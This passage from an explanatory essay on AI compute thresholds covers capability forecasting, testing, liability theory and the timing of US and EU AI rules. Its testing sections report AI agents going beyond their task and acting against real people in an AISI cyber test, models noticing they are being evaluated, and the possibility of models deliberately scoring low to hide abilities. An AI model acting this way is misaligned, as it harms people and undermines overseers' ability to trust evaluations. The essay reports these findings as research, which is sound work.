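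The study suggests that researchers could also forecast the probabilities of wrong answers, which would make test scores easier to predict. Averaging scores across benchmarks helps too, and the study cites earlier work that found clearer trends when it combined dozens of them. But an average is of little use to a regulator concerned about one dangerous ability, because a model could improve a great deal in that ability while improving only a little on most tasks.

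### Forecasts since 2025

Recent work has improved forecasts, but they still aren't dependable. Some researchers had found that the relation between pre-training loss and task performance becomes a straight line after a suitable mathematical transformation. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found a close fit in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with almost the same loss can differ substantially on tasks, so an accurate forecast of loss doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of ability.

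Part of the error comes from the test itself. *Signal and Noise* (2025) examined forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks. The scores fluctuated between the last few saved copies from the same training run. The paper treats this fluctuation as an approximate lower limit on forecasting error, because even a perfect formula can't predict random changes. All-or-nothing scores aren't always harder to predict. Some trivia tests that require a short, exact answer had smaller forecast errors than averages over many tasks.

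The smallest errors come from forecasts that use results from the training run itself. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the past scores and losses of openly available models. It predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard type of scaling curve. The method needs scores from earlier in a run, so a developer can use it to forecast the later stages of training, but it can't replace a measure that a regulator needs before training starts.

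An error of about two percentage points is small on a test where models score 60%, but large when success is rare and dangerous. If a model's chance of completing an attack rose twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, a forecast that missed the increase entirely would still be within the usual range of error.

Post-training also makes capabilities harder to predict, because it can change a model's scores while pre-training compute stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the upper range of scores that models with a given amount of pre-training compute reach after post-training. This is more useful for safety than an average, because a regulator wants to know how capable a model might become. But the estimate reflects the post-training methods developers have used so far, and better methods could raise it.

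### Tests during training

A developer can test a model during training by saving copies of it, called checkpoints. Researchers routinely test checkpoints of open models, and the 2024 study of test scores used eight checkpoints for each size of one model family.

Frequent tests can limit how long a new ability goes unnoticed. The planned run in the earlier example uses 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP over 53 days. If the developer tests the model once a week, the run uses about 4.8×10²⁴ FLOP between tests, or 13% of the total. If an ability appeared suddenly and the tests could detect it, the developer would find it within a week, plus the time needed to run the tests. The developer could then pause the run, improve its security or tell a regulator.

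Checkpoints are harder to test well than finished models. Before post-training, a model may continue the text of an instruction instead of following it, so it may fail a task it has the knowledge to do. Methods that bring out a large model's abilities can also fail on a weaker one. Wei and colleagues describe an instruction-tuning method that made models trained with 7×10²¹ FLOP or less perform worse, but improved those trained with about 10²³ FLOP. Asking models to write out their reasoning worked better than ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ FLOP. If the same holds within a single training run, a developer that tries such a method on an early checkpoint could wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

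### Tests of finished models

Testing a finished model usually gives a lower bound on its abilities. A model that succeeds at a task under fair conditions has the ability, but one that fails may also have it, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon.

A model's chance of success can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. According to the DeepMind paper, modern language models often find at least one correct answer to a complex problem when they can make many attempts. An attacker may need only one success, provided they can recognise it.

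A long series of failures does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A model with a 3% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing 100 independent attempts in a row. More attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not show what the model could do with a better prompt or a tool that the testers did not provide.

A high score on a public test can also overstate a model's ability if the model saw the answers during training. OpenAI found that parts of the BIG-Bench benchmark had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, so it left the benchmark out of its results. For exams, it also scored GPT-4 without the questions the model had seen in training, and reported the lower of the two scores.

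Some tests are dangerous to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task and acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. The testers had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attack. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and introducing real-time monitoring. Tests are safer when agents have fewer permissions, but they may reveal less about what a model could do with more.

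Test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave differently outside the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

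That figure does not show how often the suspicion changed what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic. In 43% of the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an examination of the model's internal workings linked awareness of being tested to a particular choice. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema notes that Anthropic published little about the direction or size of the effect.

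*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models responded to things such as warnings and restrictions during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what people usually fear. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, while giving it a false purpose made them worse. The study concerned safe behaviour, and it does not rule out a model hiding its abilities. The results suggest that testers need to measure directly how a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour, instead of assuming that suspicion always makes the model look safer.

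### What people learn only in use

Users keep finding new ways to get better results from a finished model. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, researchers found that asking it to work step by step improved its answers to reasoning problems, without any worked examples or further training. Tests in 2020 could not have included this method because nobody had thought of it yet.

Later tools and training can add much more. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements are worth a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. If so, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could eventually perform like an unimproved model trained with 5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶ FLOP. The upper figure is above the American thresholds, although the original training run is far below them. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by trying likely improvements before release, but it can't try methods that don't exist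 yet. If it releases the model's weights, other people can retrain the model without telling the developer.

Users also try things the developer did not have in mind. The DeepMind paper describes deployment as one of the best ways to discover new capabilities, because people use a model for whatever they find useful. Regulators learn more about a model as more people use it, but an undiscovered problem can then affect more people. A company can reduce this risk by releasing the model to a small group first, although a small group will discover less.

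Harm is even harder to know in advance because it depends on people as well as on the model. Heim and Koessler point to the number, skill and willingness of attackers, and to society's ability to cope with attacks and failures. Suppose a model raises an amateur's chance of carrying out an attack from 1% to 3%. On average, it adds one successful attack if 50 people try and 100 if 5,000 people try, but it may add none if defenders fix the weakness first. A developer can measure this increase at least approximately before release, but can only guess how many people will attack and how quickly defenders will respond.

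### What is knowable at each stage

Before training, the small runs behind a capability forecast add some information to the planned compute, but the developer holds their results.

The table ranks five quantities from the easiest to the hardest to know in advance:

| Quantity | Before training | From the start of training to release | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training compute | Estimate, with an error of up to 30% allowed in the EU | Count, with some uncertainty about what to include | Grows if the developer continues training |
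| 2. Loss | Forecast from small runs; the error grows with the gap in compute | Direct measurement | Changes only with further training |
| 3. Scores on familiar tests | Rough forecast; a simple trend fitted 39% of cases in one review | Forecast to within about two percentage points on average in one study; then a measured score | Can rise with better tools and prompts |
| 4. Abilities that smaller models lack | No dependable forecast or standard margin of error | A lower bound from tests | Users may find more; estimates put later gains at 5 to 20 times the training compute |
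| 5. Harm | Guesswork | Scenarios based on test results, with no known margin of error | Partial records, after the harm has happened |

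## Why do notification and licensing rules need a trigger known in advance?

Notification and licensing rules apply before something happens, so a company must be able to tell in advance whether they cover it. Advocates of compute thresholds build on this point. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI models could cause harms that nobody can undo or pay for.
2. To prevent such a harm, the law has to impose duties before it happens, and sometimes before a developer trains the model.
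3. A duty that applies before an event needs a trigger that people can observe before that event.
4. Before training, a developer can estimate a model's training compute but cannot know what the model will be able to do.
5. Lawmakers should therefore use training compute as the trigger.

Heim and Koessler point out that nobody can measure harm until it has happened, when it is too late to undo. They conclude that for large or irreversible harms, regulators also need "ex ante metrics that measure risk in advance".

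The fourth premise supports only duties that begin before training, since a developer can test a finished model before release.

### Why not just make companies pay?

A government could let companies build what they like and make them pay for any harm, which would require no advance measure. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether a company could pay in full for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

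A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses the problem mathematically. A company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would cause harm h, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises:

x + p(x)h

But a company can't pay more than its assets, y, and victims sue only with probability q. The company therefore minimises:

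x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)

Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a model that could cause $100 billion of damage, with an 80% chance of a lawsuit if it does. The company can lose at most its $10 billion, so it counts the harm as only $8 billion. A safeguard that costs $50 million and cuts the probability of an accident from 1% to 0.5% would reduce the expected damage by $500 million but the company's expected payments by only $40 million, so the company would have no financial reason to adopt it.

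This problem could easily arise in AI. A developer just above California's revenue line of $500 million might be unable to pay for even a billion-dollar disaster. The largest AI companies could pay $1 billion, but perhaps not $100 billion. Victims may also not sue when harm is widely spread or hard to trace to its source, as Shavell notes. For example, someone who falls ill in an epidemic may never learn that a model helped to start it.

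Safety regulation holds a company to the required standard however few assets it has. But in Shavell's model, the regulator does not know how much harm each company could cause, so it sets a single standard to suit the average risk. As a result, companies that pose less risk than average have to spend too much on care, while more dangerous companies can spend too little.

In the model, it is often best to use both regulation and liability. Regulation sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to do more, so the minimum can be lower than it would be under regulation alone. Liability adds nothing if companies have very few assets or almost never face a lawsuit. Regulation would be unnecessary if companies could always pay and victims always sued.

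In this model, a compute threshold could reduce the regulator's ignorance by identifying developers whose AI models could probably do more harm. The regulator can then impose a stricter standard on them alone. How much this helps depends on how well compute predicts potential harm.

Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, also gives a reason against rules that apply before harm occurs. Liability creates administrative costs only when there is harm, whereas regulation usually creates them more often. He lists other responses to companies that cannot pay, such as requiring anyone who takes part in a harmful activity to hold a minimum amount of assets. But this requirement also applies before any harm occurs, so lawmakers would still need an early trigger to decide which developers it covers.

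### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a more general problem of timing. He argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time they can see the consequences, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and Educational Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates this as a choice between two alternatives, each with an undesirable consequence.

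A single AI model presents a smaller version of the problem Collingridge described for whole technologies. A developer can change its plans cheaply before training, but has spent most of the money by the time training ends. OpenAI's Sam Altman reported that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. A regulator that objects to a finished model is asking the company to write off much of its investment, and can expect more resistance than at the planning stage.

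A compute threshold lets a regulator act before it knows what a particular model will do. The regulator relies instead on knowing that the most capable language models have usually been among those trained with the most compute. Genus and Stirling find a similar idea in Collingridge's work. They suggest that knowledge about a class of similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes, even before they understand the technology.

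However, many of Collingridge's proposals aimed to make late corrections easier. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to choose technologies that work well even when people make mistakes. For example, it is easier to change course with many small units than with a few large ones.

For AI, this suggests that early triggers matter most for irreversible steps. A company can restrict or withdraw a model it offers through its own website, but it can't recall model weights it has published. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests, partly for this reason, that open models may warrant a lower compute threshold for some requirements.

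### Why choose compute?

Many facts about a model are available early, so the need for an early trigger does not by itself point to compute. Heim and Koessler give six reasons for choosing it:

- Compute correlates with capabilities, and therefore with risk.
- It is easy and cheap to measure.
- It is hard to circumvent. A developer that uses less compute will generally get a weaker model, whereas it could deliberately lower a test score without making the model less capable.
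- Developers can estimate it before training and calculate it before release.
- Outsiders, such as cloud providers, can check it without seeing the model.
- It tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, and ten times as much for 10²⁶.

They also gave rough ratings to eleven possible measures. Here are their ratings for five of them:

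| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training? | Available before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Yes |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Sometimes |
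| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour compute thresholds, but they usefully separate timing from the other advantages. Five of the eleven measures are available before training. Risk estimates are available as early as compute and correlate better with risk, but they are much harder to make. The case for compute therefore rests on early availability combined with other features, such as ease of measurement.

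Compute's main weakness, also included in the table, is that it tracks risk less closely than capability tests do. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, while a measure that tracks risk more closely can justify burdensome, definitive ones. On this view, regulators should use compute to decide whom to examine, and tests and risk assessments to decide what safeguards to require.

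They make an exception for a few precautions, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. A developer needs these before it knows what the model can do, so compute has to serve as the trigger. If tests later show that the model is safe, the developer should be able to drop the precautions.

Some critics of compute thresholds also recognise how little anyone knows about a model's capabilities before training. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that falling costs and more efficient training will make any fixed threshold outdated. It also discusses a proposed American rule that would have required cloud providers to check the identity of certain customers. The rule referred to large models whose "potential capabilities" could be used in cyberattacks. The article questions how a cloud provider could know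 these capabilities before training, and suggests that even the developer might not know them. It predicts that officials would end up using a compute threshold.

### What chemical safety rules do

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish rules by the stage of a company's work they target. Rules about planning require a company to study its risks and decide how to manage them. Rules about acting prescribe particular equipment or methods. Rules about output set a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let the company decide how to meet it.

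Rules that require specific results work well when the government can measure those results accurately and cheaply. Rules that require specific actions work well when companies operate in similar ways and their technology is stable. Rules that require companies to make plans have the strongest justification when neither set of conditions holds. This seems to be true of leading AI developers, since the harm from their models is hard to measure in advance and their methods change quickly.

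Whichever stage a rule targets, it also needs a way to decide whom to cover. American chemical safety law requires companies to plan for safety, but its trigger is an input, the amount of a dangerous chemical that a company uses. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators looked for new ways to prevent such disasters. In 1990, Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to list dangerous chemicals and to require safety management from companies that used more than a specified amount.

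A company knows how much of a chemical it plans to use, so it can tell before any accident whether the rule will apply. If it does, the company must work out what could go wrong, write operating procedures and arrange an audit every three years. The amount of the chemical determines which companies must do this analysis, and the analysis helps determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler want AI regulators to use compute in much the same way.

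The comparison is imperfect because the amount of a chemical on a site limits how much can leak, but training compute sets no similar limit on the harm a model can do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, was used to search for toxic molecules and found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents. Small specialised models can be dangerous too, and regulators need ways other than compute thresholds to find them.

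Regulators can occasionally use an input measure to estimate an outcome, as well as to decide whom to examine. Coglianese and Lazer note that regulators can calculate a company's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without measuring the gas itself. This works because a fuel's carbon content largely determines how much carbon dioxide it produces. Compute is much more loosely linked to harm, so a large training run is a good reason to investigate a model but a poor basis for estimating how much damage it will do.

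### Deciding whom to test

Suppose a law required developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, but only if the models had such abilities. A developer would need the test result to know whether it had to run the test. Transformer therefore argues that regulators need some threshold to decide which models to evaluate.

This circularity arises only when the duty to run a test depends on the result of that same test. A law can use test results to trigger a different duty, such as a requirement for stronger safeguards. It can also use a quick test of general ability to select models for weeks of examination by specialists, although a developer might deliberately make its model do badly on the quick test.

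A duty to test a model needs a trigger other than the test's own result. Training compute is one option, but lawmakers could also require tests of every model, or of every model from a large company.

The main objection to testing every model is cost. Transformer argued in 2024 that such a requirement would ruin many startups. It would also force companies to run thousands of tests on models that were very unlikely to be dangerous.

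### What a filter saves and what it misses

An example shows when a compute filter is worth using. Suppose developers produce 1,000 models, ten of which are dangerous, and testing each model thoroughly costs $1 million. Suppose also, for now, that a test always identifies a dangerous model and that the developer then prevents the harm. A compute threshold selects 50 models for testing, including nine of the ten dangerous ones.

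| Policy | Models tested | Cost of tests | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 | $0 | 0 | 10 |
| Test only models above the threshold | 50 | $50 million | 9 | 1 |
| Test every model | 1,000 | $1 billion | 10 | 0 |

The filter saves $950 million compared with testing every model, but it misses one dangerous model. It is cheaper overall unless that model causes an expected loss of more than $950 million. If the model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the disaster would have to cost more than $9.5 billion to outweigh the saving. At a 1% chance, it would have to cost more than $95 billion.

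The filter is the best of the three policies if each dangerous model would cause an expected loss of between about $5.6 million and $950 million. Below that range, the tests cost more than they save, and above it, testing every model is best.

These limits depend on the assumptions:

- If a test cost $10,000 instead of $1 million, the upper limit would fall from $950 million to $9.5 million. As tests become cheaper, the case for filtering gets weaker.
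- If the 50 selected models included only five of the ten dangerous ones, the upper limit would fall to $190 million, because testing the other 950 models would find five more dangerous models instead of one.
- If tests identified only 80% of the dangerous models, the upper limit would rise to about $1.19 billion, because testing the remaining models would be less likely to find the dangerous one.

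The case for compute thresholds starts from harms so large that no company could pay for them. If the missed model in this example could cause such a harm, spending another $950 million to find it might be good value. Supporters of a filter therefore have to show that dangerous models below the threshold are extremely rare, and one in 950 may not be rare enough. Transformer answers that new dangers will probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute, so regulators can detect them before they spread to smaller models. This argument depends on models trained with more compute continuing to be more capable.

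The same numbers help explain why Heim and Koessler don't want compute to determine the safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million per model. If a law required them for all 50 models above the threshold, companies would spend $1 billion, including $820 million on models that weren't dangerous. If developers tested all 50 first and protected only the nine dangerous ones, they would spend $230 million, including the cost of the tests.

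This calculation doesn't require knowing a model's compute before training. The filter would work just as well if developers calculated compute after training and used it to decide which models to test before release. It saves money because compute is cheap to measure, whether or not it is known early.

### Medicines and online platforms

Medicines are a hard case for the argument because regulators license them based on measured effects, rather than using the size of a company's research budget as a proxy for a drug's potential danger. A company must apply for approval to sell a new medicine, and the regulator examines the results of its clinical trials.

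Companies know in advance whether they need a medicine licence, because the trigger is the intention to sell a medicine. This trigger only determines who must apply, and regulators base their decision on evidence that companies collect later. An AI licensing system could likewise use one measure to decide which developers need a licence and another to decide whether they get it.

Companies also need permission before they test an experimental drug on people. At that stage, regulators have only the trial plan and earlier evidence, such as laboratory and animal studies. They can accept more uncertainty because a trial exposes far fewer people than general sale does. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a small group first, but this would be less reassuring if a single user could cause a disaster.

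If every AI model needed a licence, the rule would cover students and hobbyists as well as large companies. Lawmakers therefore have a good reason to narrow its scope, and compute is a convenient way to do so. But if the licence is for release, the developer needs to know only before release whether the rule applies.

The EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users for online platforms depends on a number that nobody knows until after launch. Lawmakers could wait for that number because many of the harms that worried them grow with a platform's audience, so users can still be counted before most of the harm occurs.

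The same reasoning applies to some risks from AI. The EU's AI Act lists a model's reach among the factors the Commission can consider when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. It presumes a high impact on the EU market if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Heim and Koessler accept that the number of users correlates with the risk of accidents and, to some extent, misuse, but they note that it is a weak indicator of other dangers, such as the theft of a model before release. A regulator that waited for user numbers would also be too late if the first few users could cause irreversible harm.

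Both cases fit the claim that a duty needs a trigger people can observe before the duty applies. But they count against the assumptions that the trigger must be an input measure and that the duty must begin before training.

### What each kind of rule needs

A regulator that wants notice before a training run has to rely mainly on inputs such as planned compute, because there is no model to test yet and forecasts of new abilities are unreliable.

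Capability tests can sometimes provide a trigger in advance, because a developer can test its current model before training the next one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions proposals for "evaluation-gated scaling", in which further development depends on test results. In a simple version, a company whose latest model reached a certain score would have to notify the regulator before training a larger one. This rule would miss a new company with no earlier model, and it could miss a sudden jump from a model that scored well below the limit. A compute threshold could cover both cases.

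A licence to train is harder to design than a duty to notify, because the regulator has to decide whether to allow the run. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, an American proposal from 2024, would have required developers of high-compute models to submit a safety plan and get a permit before training or deployment. Before training, the regulator could use compute to identify which developers needed a permit, but it would have to judge each safety plan to decide whether to grant one. Because that judgement would cover how the developer intended to protect the model and when it would stop the run, such a licence is a rule about planning in Coglianese and Lazer's terms.

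A regulator can base a licence to release a model on test results, which have gaps but provide much more information about a particular model than its training compute does. Refusing a licence because of compute alone would ignore the best evidence available. The regulator could still use compute to decide which developers must apply, but at this stage it could also use a cheap screening test.

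## Is advance knowledge the reason lawmakers chose compute?

The evidence is mixed on whether lawmakers chose compute because developers know it early. If they did, their rules should impose duties early, and the official record should mention timing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and California's vetoed SB 1047 were both written to reach companies before training, and the EU act's explanatory text mentions that developers know their compute in advance. But the state laws passed since then make little use of that knowledge, and California's lawmakers wrote more about protecting small companies than about timing.

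### What each rule requires, and when

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to develop them. The order defined these as large, general models that could do well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping to make biological weapons. Companies had to report "any ongoing or planned activities" in training the models, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests.

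A company can't be sure before training whether its model will fit a definition based on abilities. The order avoided this problem with an interim rule. Until the department set detailed technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The duty applied before training because the order also referred to intent and planned activities. The threshold alone would not have had this effect, since it referred to a model that "was trained" with that much compute.

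The EU's AI Act also starts from abilities. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" and uses the 10²⁵ threshold only to presume that a model has them. The two-week deadline for notice in Article 52 runs from the day the model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". Because of the second phrase, some notices fall due before or during training. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that Article 55 then imposes stricter requirements on the company, including to test the model, work to reduce systemic risks, protect against theft and report serious incidents.

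California's SB 1047 would have imposed the heaviest duties before training. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. "Before beginning to initially train" such a model, a developer would have had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse
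- be able to shut it down completely
- write a safety protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down
- publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state's Attorney General.

As with compute, a developer could determine early whether a model met the cost condition. The developer was to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so later price changes would not have affected whether the law covered the model.

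An earlier draft would have let a developer determine before training whether its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", according to the summary on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. That would have required a harder kind of forecast, a judgement about a model that did not yet exist. The final version dropped the exemption.

SB 1047 also imposed duties on developers at later stages. Before releasing a model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk remained.

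California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is much lighter. Its duties begin no earlier than the start of training, because the final text defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" the necessary compute for it.

Lawmakers added the words about intent late. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes a version of the bill without them. They appear in the version the committee analysed in September. That second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or plans to train" a frontier model, a broader description than the one in the law itself.

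These words make the law apply earlier to a company training its first model above the threshold. Suppose a new company starts a run of 2×10²⁶ operations that will take 100 days at a steady speed. Under SB 53, it is a frontier developer on the first day. If the law counted only the operations already performed, the company would become one on day 50. Companies that have already trained a model above the threshold are already frontier developers, so the words make no difference to them. They presumably include most of the companies that worried lawmakers.

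None of SB 53's main duties requires a developer to do anything before it starts its first large training run. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The September amendments also made the duty to report arise later in an incident. In the July version, the theft of a model's weights was a critical safety incident in itself. In the final law, it counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company does not have to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

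The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's and Illinois's laws with California's as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53 (10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company could carry out all of these duties without knowing a model's compute before training.

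The table compares the four rules whose timing differs most:

| Rule | Before training starts | Before release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Report planned training and security measures | Report the results of safety tests | No separate duty |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, if the company already knows the model will cross the line | Test the model; reduce systemic risks | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
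| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Secure the model; be able to shut it down; write and publish a safety protocol | Assess the risk of critical harm; add safeguards | Report within 72 hours |
| SB 53 | Nothing for a company's first large run | Publish a transparency report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

### Timing in the official record

Recital 112 of the EU act has the clearest statement about advance knowledge. It says that training a general-purpose model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". Companies can therefore know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

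This is good evidence that European lawmakers had advance knowledge in mind when they wrote the law, but the recital gives it as a reason for the deadline. The reason for choosing compute is in Recital 111, which calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Recital 111 also says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. That comes close to an argument for using an early proxy, but the recital doesn't make that argument.

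The Californian record for SB 1047 contains less explanation. The bill's opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the importance of innovation, but give no reason for using compute. The evidence comes from the bill's design. Lawmakers wanted duties to apply before training, so they needed a trigger that companies could know by then. A planned budget alone could have met that need, and the bill did use cost as well as compute.

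In his veto message, which the committee quotes at length, Governor Gavin Newsom treated acting early and using compute as separate issues. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected to a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. These facts depend mostly on how people use a model, and a developer often can't know them before training. The message doesn't discuss how a law could use them and still apply early.

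After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025. It contains the most explicit discussion of timing in the American record. The report calls the moment when a quantity can first be measured its "determination time", which comes earlier for compute than for test results or wider effects.

The report gives two reasons why advance knowledge matters. Companies that know earlier that a law will cover them have more time to prepare. Some duties also make no sense if a developer learns of them too late. For example, it can't be expected to follow special rules for its training data if it finds out only after deployment that those rules apply.

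Determination time is only one of the report's considerations, though. Its default advice is to choose a measure that matches the law's purpose, then consider practical matters such as timing, ease of measurement and whether outsiders can check the result. On this basis, the experts found thresholds based on risk tests and real-world impact promising, despite their practical problems. They advised against using compute alone and thought it might work best as a first filter that is easy to apply.

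Parts of this discussion seem to have gone directly into SB 53. The bill's criteria for revising its definitions include early knowledge, simplicity and outside verification, which match the report's three considerations in the same order. The early knowledge criterion includes the phrase "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible". In the July version, the Attorney General could change the definition of a covered developer, guided by these criteria. Under the final law, the California Department of Technology applies them but can only make recommendations to the legislature. The department invited public comments on the definitions until June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

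California's lawmakers valued advance knowledge enough to write it into the law's instructions for revising the threshold. But the threshold figure of 10²⁶ had already appeared in the 2023 executive order and in SB 1047 before the experts began work, and California's fullest explanation came later.

### Other reasons for choosing compute

Lawmakers may have chosen compute simply because it gives them a single number that is easy to put in a statute. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) commented on an earlier version of the Californian report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They argued that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk, and thought that compute, combined with other measures, met these conditions better than company size. They added that a compute threshold is hard to evade and that companies usually know whether they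 are covered, because the amounts of compute they use differ by factors of ten or more.

This explanation overlaps with the one based on advance knowledge. Arnold and Bernardo define clarity partly by how confidently a company can predict that a rule will affect it. A lawmaker who calls compute "clear" might therefore mean that it is easy to write down, that companies can know it early, or both.

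*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that regulations use thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending more often than direct measures of what a system can do. Companies already track all three numbers, but revenue provides no information about a particular model before training. If lawmakers use revenue for the same kind of rule as computing power, ease of measurement probably explains more of their choices than early knowledge of a model does.

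In California, the best-documented motive is protecting smaller companies. SB 53's findings call for laws that track the most advanced AI while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but they include no reason for using compute as the measure. In July 2025, the committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups. By September, the threshold had risen to $500 million, one of several changes the committee attributed to opponents' concerns.

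SB 53's revenue threshold delays the law's main duties for some companies because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Suppose a startup trains a model above 10²⁶ operations in 2026, releases it early in 2027 and earns $600 million that year, its first substantial revenue. It becomes a frontier developer in 2026 but a large frontier developer only in 2028. Until then, it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or include summaries of its risk assessments in the transparency report. Lawmakers who cared most about early coverage probably wouldn't have made these duties depend on the previous year's revenue.

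SB 1047's cost condition also favoured smaller companies, and it would have weakened the compute threshold over time. The bill would have covered only models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a $100 million cost threshold, though the Californian report describes it as using a cost threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million, so a run would have needed about 1.4×10²⁶ FLOP to cost $100 million. If the price of computing had then halved, the bill would have covered only runs above about 2.9×10²⁶ FLOP, ignoring its adjustment for inflation. The state could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but not the requirement that a model also cost more than $100 million.

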